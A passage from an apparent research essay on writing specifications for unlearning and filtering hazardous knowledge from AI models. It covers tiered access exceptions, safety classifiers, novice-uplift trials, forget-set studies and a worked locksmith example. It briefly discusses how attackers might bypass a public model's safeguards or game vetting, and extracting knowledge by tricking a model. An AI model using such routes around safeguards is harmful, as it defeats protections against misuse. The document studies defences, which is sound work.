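If a developer had really removed the knowledge from its public model, it could not restore that knowledge for approved users by relaxing a classifier, but it could keep a second set of weights that retains it. This takes little extra compute after unlearning, because the developer already has the original model. It takes a lot after training-data filtering, because the developer has to train a second model or give the filtered one extensive further training. Selective gradient masking could produce both versions in one training run. The developer would leave the part of the network reserved for hazardous knowledge on for approved users and set it to zero for everyone else. An attacker who bypassed the public model's safeguards would then gain much less, though the developer would have to guard the full version closely.

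Another option is to keep only the restricted model and let it read from a library of the withheld documents when it answers approved users. This could work, because the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did well on questions about a paper when they had its abstract. It would also allow narrower exceptions. For example, the locksmiths' company could give a member access to the manual for only the lock they are servicing, record each use, and end access when the job is done.

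A model given a few documents will probably still reason less well about a field than one that learned it from thousands. Removal methods that scramble a model's processing of a subject also stopped it from using the abstracts. This helps against an attacker with a search engine, but it would make the library useless to approved researchers. A developer that plans to make exceptions this way should therefore choose filtering, or an unlearning method that leaves the model able to read about the subject.

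### Clearance, need-to-know and licenses

Officials who control classified information have long judged whether a person is trustworthy separately from whether she needs the information. Under Executive Order 13526, a person may see classified information only if officials have found her eligible, she has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and she needs that particular information for her official work. A submarine engineer with a clearance therefore may not read about warheads unless her work requires it.

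Anthropic's cybersecurity program follows part of this model. The company advises customers to give each team only the tier it needs, and a customer can give Red Team seats only to members of the team named in its application. On the smaller Team plan, though, Defense Access applies to every user in the organization, including those who don't work in security. Even the strictest tier grants access for a type of work, rather than to specific information as need-to-know does. In biology, need-to-know would mean giving a vaccine researcher the withheld material on the virus she studies for the length of her project.

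Export licenses add the recipient's nationality and, often, an end date. Checking nationality requires identity documents, which Anthropic could not collect quickly enough in June. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* describes how such checks reduce consumers' privacy, since the company may store their identity cards, photographs and facial measurements. A rule based on nationality also excludes trustworthy people. A group of US organizations regained access to Mythos 5 first, while partners abroad waited, and in September Mythos 5.1 was still available only to US organizations.

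### Are the exceptions fair and safe?

One objection to tiered access is that it favors large institutions. Individuals can get only the lowest of Anthropic's cybersecurity tiers, and some could not get even that through the coding tool Cursor. In a Cursor support forum thread, *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a user learned that the program was open to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans.

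Anthropic makes some allowance for small firms. A penetration-testing company without the usual accreditation can submit a year-old business registration, proof that at least two of its testers are certified, public information about its services, and a recent work sample or client reference. People can also benefit without being approved themselves. Claude Enterprise customers outside the program can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code and suggests patches. With separate permission, an approved security firm can use the model for clients, who see only the reviewed results. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain.

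These allowances strengthen a second objection, that the vetting is too weak. A patient adversary could register a company and hire certified testers. Applicants also vouch for some of their own security controls, such as background checks, and an honest organization can have a dishonest employee or lose a password. The best reply is that vetting is only one barrier. Limits on seats reduce the number of accounts someone could steal, retained data lets Anthropic investigate, and the remaining bans apply to everyone. But these protections all depend on the developer running the model, because if it gives approved users the full weights, a single leak would let others use the model without them.

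Delay and arbitrary decisions are harder to excuse. According to the October version of the program's rules, Red Team reviews were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but to the same company, which may narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion. An outside appeal would most help applicants the reviewers know least about, such as a public-health laboratory in a country where the developer has no staff. A recognized university or professional body could also vouch for its members, so that each small institution would not have to assemble the evidence alone.

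Good exceptions are worth this effort because they let a developer draw a wider line. Suppose widening the line would prevent harm h and cost legitimate users c. Exceptions restore a share e of what those users lost and cost v to run, while a share m of the harm returns through approved users. Widening the line is then worthwhile if

h(1 − m) > c(1 − e) + v

Suppose the locksmiths' company is considering removing all lock-picking knowledge instead of just the instructions for common locks, with h = 30 and c = 100. Without exceptions, the wider line does more harm than good. If exceptions restore 80% of the loss at a cost of 5 and let 10% of the harm return, the benefit is 27 and the total loss is 25, so the wider line is just worth it. If they restore only 70%, the total loss rises to 35 and the company should keep the narrower line.

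The value of e must reflect what the exceptions achieve now, not what the developer hopes they will achieve. Anthropic introduced its broad restriction on biology in June, and in August it was still promising exceptions for professional researchers. By September it had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences program. For much of that summer, most professional researchers were subject to the restriction and had no exception.

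Exceptions also work better for a few thousand specialists than for millions of occasional users. No company will vet every biology teacher or every nurse with a question about an infection, and few of them would apply. If a topic is part of ordinary teaching or patient care, the developer has to leave it in the public model.

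## What should the specification of a forget set contain?

A specification works if two people who have never met would use it to put the same passage in the same set, and if anyone who objects can find out which rule they applied. The WMDP and *Deep Ignorance* teams published no such document. It would contain the eight parts in the table. Some are supported by experiments on AI models, and others only by analogy with the older systems.

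| Part | What it settles | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who the attacker is, which step stops them, and how much help is too much | Analogy; a laboratory trial bears on hands-on skill |
| Topics | Which facts and procedures to remove, and why | Analogy with classification guides |
| Exclusions | Which neighboring knowledge to keep | Experiment, on classifiers |
| Paired examples | What lies just inside and just outside the line | Experiments, mostly on harmless targets |
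| Doubtful items | What a labeler does when unsure | Analogy, plus arithmetic |
| Combinations | When to remove a harmless item because of what it completes | Analogy, plus a logical argument |
| Authority and appeal | Who decides, and who can object | Analogy |
| Review date | When the rule expires unless someone renews it | Analogy |

### An attacker, a step and an amount of help

A labeler who is given only the word "bioterrorism" can connect almost any microbiology paper to it. If she knows that the concern is an untrained person getting past one particular stage, she can ask whether a passage would help that person do so.

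The amount of help is the hardest part to state. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe software that screens conversations with Anthropic's Claude for weapons information. They argue that a chatbot gives a non-expert significant help only if its answers are reliable, cover the vast majority of that person's questions, and are detailed and specific. A labeler can judge whether a single passage is detailed and specific, but reliability and coverage depend on everything the model knows, so the developer has to test the model for them.

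Sharma and colleagues also offer a rough calculation of what partial help is worth. Suppose an attack takes ten steps, and full instructions give a novice a 95% chance at each. The chance of completing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If safeguards leave the novice with full instructions for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the rest, which gives only a 50% chance, then:

average chance per step = 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

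chance of completing ten steps = 0.77¹⁰ ≈ 7%

On this model, removal can be worthwhile even if it is far from complete. But Sharma and colleagues present the model only as an illustration, and it assumes the novice gets one attempt at each step. With three independent attempts at each step, each with a 77% chance of success, the chance of completing every step rises from 7% to about 88%. A threat statement should therefore include the attacker's time and materials as well as their training.

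### Hands-on skill

Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and cannot easily put into words. If an attack depends on it, a novice can fail even when a model supplies every written fact, so removing those facts achieves less than it appears to.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of whether AI helps novices do laboratory biology. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks modeled on making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use leading AI models without safety classifiers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did get further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that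 the researchers tracked, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%, a difference that could be chance). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial doesn't isolate tacit knowledge as the thing that protected the procedure. In one task the models frequently supplied wrong sequences and materials, which is a failure of ordinary written knowledge. Only nine participants finished, so the results are also compatible with AI multiplying the completion rate by anything from 0.24 to 2.6. The models dated from mid-2025, and the results may not hold for newer ones.

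Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a demanding virology procedure. That guidance is weaker evidence than a novice succeeding by following it, which Hong and colleagues looked for and seldom found. The bomber's case is harder to dismiss, because their trial tested ordinary volunteers over eight weeks, while he was unusual and had plenty of time. The Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, also expects language models to replace some of the knowledge people used to gain only through experience, partly by helping them troubleshoot.

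A threat statement should therefore specify the attacker's assumed skill. If novices fail at a step because they lack manual skill, removing textbook facts about it deprives students of useful material and adds little protection. Text that explains hands-on skill, such as troubleshooting advice, may deserve removal more than the basic instructions do. The statement should also date its assumptions about skill, because models that get better at interpreting images will supply more of the help that used to require a teacher. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 60% of the AI group uploaded images for the models to analyze.

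### Anthropic's two lists

The lists behind Sharma and colleagues' classifiers are the fullest public example of a written rule for hazardous text. Anthropic calls these lists a constitution. A language model uses them to write thousands of harmful and harmless conversations, and the classifiers are then trained on those conversations. The published example covers chemical weapons.

Its forbidden list combines things with activities, as the 2012 policy on dual-use biology did. The things are chemicals on the strictest schedule of the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the activities are acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponizing them. Another entry covers getting around controls, and also applies to chemicals on the treaty's second schedule. Two labelers who look up whether a chemical is on a schedule should get the same answer. But an unlisted chemical with similar effects falls outside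 the rule, much as horsepox fell outside the 2012 policy.

The permitted list is far longer. It includes ordinary chemistry, such as soap, batteries and school laboratory procedures. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, which keeps the classifier from becoming a general detector of bad behavior. The remaining entries are harmless and unrelated to chemical weapons, but several use words from the forbidden list. Examples are the purification of natural gas, scaling up agriculture and "release systems for a computer program". These entries presumably teach the classifier not to treat "purification" alone as a sign of danger. Peleg and colleagues' finer data set served the same purpose for the word "Challenger".

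To test the permitted list, Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers without the conversations written from it but kept a general pool of harmless text. Including those conversations improved resistance to attacks by more than 40%. The list does more than reduce false alarms, because a classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry can use a stricter threshold without blocking more of it, and so catches more attacks. Leaving out any of the three kinds of permitted entry made the classifiers worse. This is the best experimental support for writing exclusions down, though nobody has repeated the experiment with an unlearning method, which might respond differently.

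The classifiers still had trouble with expert material, wrongly flagging 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level exam, compared with 1.5% of those in MMLU. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the classifiers' limited ability, since larger ones made fewer such mistakes. The list may have contributed too, because few of its entries describe research chemistry. A developer writing exclusions for a biology forget set should have working virologists supply some of them.

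The published lists also have gaps as a guide for human labelers. They permit "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons without defining "basic." The forbidden list mentions how to access chemical laboratories, while the permitted list includes access to a college laboratory. Reasons for each entry might have settled such cases, but the lists include none. Some of this ambiguity is acceptable for a classifier because its input includes the user's question. The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) evaluates each answer in the context of the conversation. A passage in a forget set comes without a user or conversation, so the set's specification has to be more exact about the text itself.

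### From a rule to a set of passages

Once the rule exists, someone has to find or write the text for the forget set. Five recent studies of that step are relevant to the specification. Three used WMDP, which tests proxies for hazardous knowledge, and the other two used only harmless material.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a language model could write the forget set from a single keyword such as "biosecurity". Their system divides the keyword into ten subfields, writes 20 points on each subfield for each of four audiences, expands every point into five short chapters, and keeps the 20,000 longest sentences. They compared the result with WMDP's expert-curated sets on two models and three unlearning methods, using a score that weights forgetting and preserving general ability equally. In biology, the expert set did better in five of the six comparisons, averaging 22.4 against 17.8. In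 cybersecurity, it did better in four of six, but its average was lower (15.0 against 17.3) because mathematics accuracy fell to 4% in one of its runs.

The biology comparison somewhat unfairly favors the experts, who wrote the test questions from the same papers that make up their forget set. But the score would barely reflect the machine-written set's main defect, which is that it deliberately marks introductory science for removal. Its outline covers four audiences (elementary school, high school, undergraduate and PhD), so a quarter of its points are about biosecurity for young children. This is a reasonable way to get varied text, which Zhu and colleagues found helped in biology, but a poor way to decide what knowledge to remove. Anyone who supplies only a keyword leaves that decision to the language model.

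*From Domains to Instances* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the model that is about to undergo unlearning to write the forget set, partly by tricking it into revealing what it has learned. The paper distinguishes requests to remove a whole domain from requests to remove particular statements. For particular statements, the forget set also includes paraphrases so that unlearning isn't limited to one wording. With RMU on Llama 3 8B, the model-written biology set lowered WMDP accuracy from 71.1% to 26.5%, and MMLU accuracy only from 63.8% to 62.7%. The expert set lowered them to 28.4% and 59.1%. In cybersecurity, the expert set lowered WMDP accuracy more than the model-written set did with all three methods tested. Xu and colleagues think this is because the model had learned less about cybersecurity and so wrote worse material.

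Small score differences between forget sets are weak evidence that one set is better than another. Two teams applied RMU to Llama 3 8B with the same machine-written biology text, produced by Zhu and colleagues. Zhu and colleagues got a WMDP score of 49% and an MMLU score of 60%, while Xu and colleagues got 33% and 45%. This gap presumably comes from the settings, and it is larger than most of the gaps between forget sets.

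A forget set may not need to be large. Pal and colleagues found that a random 5% of WMDP's forget set works about as well as all of it. With RMU, they got similar results from only 1% if they trained for more than 70 passes over the data instead of one. Selecting the subset by more sophisticated methods was hardly better than choosing at random. They suspect that the documents in these sets are highly redundant. For a labeling team with a fixed budget, that is a reason to spend less on collecting thousands of typical passages and more on difficult ones near the boundary of what should be removed. However, models unlearned on small subsets sometimes recovered the knowledge faster during later training on unrelated text.

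The other two studies are about requests that don't match the knowledge they are meant to remove. In the experiment with invented people described earlier, Kim and colleagues found that narrow requests leave related facts behind and that requests to forget things the model never learned damage its other knowledge. Their explanation is that training usually adjusts weights specific to the fact it is erasing, but when there is no such fact, it adjusts weights the model uses for other things. They propose questioning the model repeatedly about the person, keeping the answers it gives consistently, and building the forget set from those. Labelers could adopt the simplest version by checking that the model knows an item before adding it. For hazardous knowledge, though, the full procedure would produce a summary of everything dangerous the model can recite, and the developer would have to guard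 that file as closely as the original model.

In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called CleanSlate around a request that a model stop reciting 50 particular songs or books, but keep reciting others and answering questions about all of them. Even for this seemingly simple request, finding the relevant text was difficult. Phrases from Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents of one training collection, and the researchers found its lyrics in a Python program and a sandwich review. Unlearning with forget sets built by standard search tools reduced recitation of the works to be forgotten by about 21% on average, and of the works to be kept by slightly more.

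They then skipped the search and gave the unlearning method the exact passages from the test. Recitation of the requested works fell by 99%, but recitation of the others fell by 86%, so even a perfect list of what to forget did not make the removal selective. The method mattered as much as the list, since one group of search-built sets reduced recitation of the requested works by 10%, 33% or 98% depending on which method used it. Verbatim lyrics are very different from hazardous knowledge, and the models may simply have learned to stop reciting anything. But a specification for biology has a much vaguer target than a song, so more selective removal seems unlikely there.

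A specification should also tell labelers whether the forget set is a complete list of what to remove or a sample of it. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) separates undoing the effect of particular training examples from removing a concept that those examples illustrate. Removing hazardous knowledge nearly always means removing a concept, so the examples have to show where that concept ends.

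### Doubtful passages, combinations and objections

Labelers will meet passages that no entry settles. Secrecy officials send these to someone more senior, which is sensible but slow, and a filter cannot do it for millions of documents. It needs a default. Let p be the probability that a passage is hazardous, H the cost of keeping it if it is, and B the cost of dropping it if it isn't. Dropping it is the better choice if

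p × H > (1 − p) × B, or p > B / (B + H)

If keeping a hazardous passage is nine times as bad as losing a harmless one, the threshold is 10%. The same formula gives the ratio implied by any threshold. One of the *Deep Ignorance* filters removed documents at a threshold of 0.0105, which is right if missing a hazardous document is about 94 times as bad as removing a harmless one. Another used 0.5, which is right if the two errors are equally bad. Since every threshold implies a ratio, the specification should state the ratio so that people can debate it. The calculation assumes that a passage the classifier scores at 10% has a one in ten chance of being hazardous, which the developer has to check.

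In unlearning, labelers can also leave a doubtful passage out of both the forget set and the retain set. That is better than guessing, but the specification should limit how often they do it. If they leave out everything near the boundary, as WMDP did with papers that matched its keywords, the retain set cannot protect any knowledge there.

For combinations of facts, *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) calls for the strict standard described earlier, under which nobody can infer a removed fact from what the model retains. A specification can limit how much this standard removes by letting a labeler mark a permitted passage for removal only if she names the whole chain of inference and shows a test in which the model completed it. If removing any one of several passages would break the chain, she should choose the one with the fewest legitimate uses.

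A named person must own the specification. As in the classification guides, each entry should identify the person who approved it, and labelers should be able to challenge it. The developer should also take complaints about the topics it publishes from people who lose knowledge. The specification should expire on a set date unless its owner renews it, and it should be reviewed whenever the developer releases a more capable model. Sharma and colleagues likewise advise updating a constitution whenever tests expose a weakness, though they note that they did not test all their advice in controlled experiments.

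### A worked specification

The locksmiths' company from earlier sections can now write its rule in full. Burglars who break windows are outside its scope.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat | An untrained person with a free week and tools from an online shop wants to open a stranger's front door without its key and without damage. The assistant should help no more than a library book on home security would. |
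| Remove | 3.1.2 Working instructions for opening a lock model now in common use. 3.1.3 Advice on correcting a failed attempt. Reason: either could let a novice open someone else's door. |
| Keep | 3.1.1 How pin locks work, that people can pick them, and the names of the tools. 3.1.4 Fitting, repair and key-cutting. 3.1.5 Warnings to owners about weak locks. |
| Doubtful passages | The master locksmith rules within a week. Failing that, the passage goes in neither set. |
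| Combinations | A permitted passage moves to the forget set only if a labeler shows that the assistant can derive a working method from it and other named passages. |
| Authority and appeal | The master locksmith approves entries. Labelers and customers can appeal to a panel that includes a tenant and a working locksmith from another firm. |
| Review | Every twelve months, and whenever the company changes the model or a listed lock goes out of use. |

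The specification includes topic 3.1.3 because lock picking relies on tacit knowledge. It is done by touch, and a beginner whose attempt fails usually can't tell why, so advice on correcting the mistake may help a burglar more than the instructions do.

Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, then label six passages without consulting each other. The passages form three pairs, with the two in each pair meant to fall on opposite sides of the line.

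| Passage | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Encyclopedia entry on how a key lifts the pins in a lock | Keep (3.1.1) | Keep (3.1.1) |
| 2. Numbered instructions for opening a popular front-door lock without its key | Remove (3.1.2) | Remove (3.1.2) |
| 3. Repair-manual page on replacing worn springs in that lock | Keep (3.1.4) | Keep (3.1.4) |
| 4. Forum reply telling a beginner why attempts on that lock keep failing | Remove (3.1.3) | Remove (3.1.3) |
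| 5. Newspaper warning that the lock has a flaw and owners should replace it | Keep (3.1.5) | Keep (3.1.5) |
| 6. Recall notice explaining the flaw so that locksmiths can fix it | Remove (3.1.2) | Keep (3.1.5) |

They agree on five of six, but two people labeling at random would also agree sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Ana marks three of the six for removal and Ben marks two, so:

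observed agreement = 5/6 ≈ 0.83

agreement expected by chance = (3/6 × 2/6) + (3/6 × 4/6) = 0.5

kappa = (0.83 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67

Six passages are far too few to judge a rule by. If Ben had also kept passage 4, kappa would have dropped to 0.33. So the company has Ana and Ben label 200 more. Both mark 20 for removal and both keep 160, while Ana alone removes 15 and Ben alone removes 5. They agree on 90% of the passages, but kappa is only 0.61, because most of the passages are obviously harmless and they would agree on about 74% by chance. They agree on half of the 40 passages that at least one of them marked for removal.

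Because each label cites a topic, the company can identify which topics are causing disagreements. Suppose 14 of the 20 disagreements involve passages like passage 6, with Ana citing 3.1.2 and Ben citing 3.1.5. Both are applying the rule correctly, but the rule contradicts itself. To settle the question, the master locksmith gives the recall notice and a lock to three office workers who have never picked one. Two of them open it within an hour, so the notice belongs in the forget set under the threat statement. The locksmith then amends 3.1.5 to cover only warnings that do not tell a reader how to use the flaw. A biology team could not run this kind of test with a real hazard, and would have to rely on expert judgment or on trials with safe substitutes.

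The forget set now starts with passages 2, 4 and 6, and the retain set with 1, 3 and 5. The company collects a few hundred more of each kind in varied wording and holds some back for testing. It also checks that the assistant knows the material it is supposed to forget. Locksmiths who need the recall notice can still get it through an approved account.

To test for over-removal, the company writes 400 questions on repairs and warnings for the same locks, which are just outside the line, and 400 on distant subjects such as cutting car keys. The assistant has to answer in its own words. Before any training, the company decides that accuracy near the line may fall by at most five points. Suppose these are the results:

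| Questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Near the line | 352 of 400 (88%) | 308 of 400 (77%) |
| Distant | 368 of 400 (92%) | 364 of 400 (91%) |
| All | 90% | 84% |

Most of the damage doesn't show in the average, just as the damage to virology didn't show in the overall MMLU score. Near the line, the assistant got 52 questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and 8 right that it had previously missed. That is a drop of 11 points with a standard error of about 1.9, so it is very unlikely to have exceeded the limit by chance. With only 100 questions, the standard error would have been about twice as large, and a drop just over the limit would have been hard to tell from noise.

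Most of the lost answers concern repairs, so the company adds repair passages to the retain set and starts again from the original model. Peleg and colleagues' results suggest that this could work, but Li and colleagues' experience with RMU suggests that it could also bring back the picking instructions, because the two kinds of text are so alike. If the instructions return, the specification is sound, but the company's unlearning method cannot carry it out. The company can then try another method, accept the loss and tell its customers, or leave the knowledge in the model and control who can ask about it.
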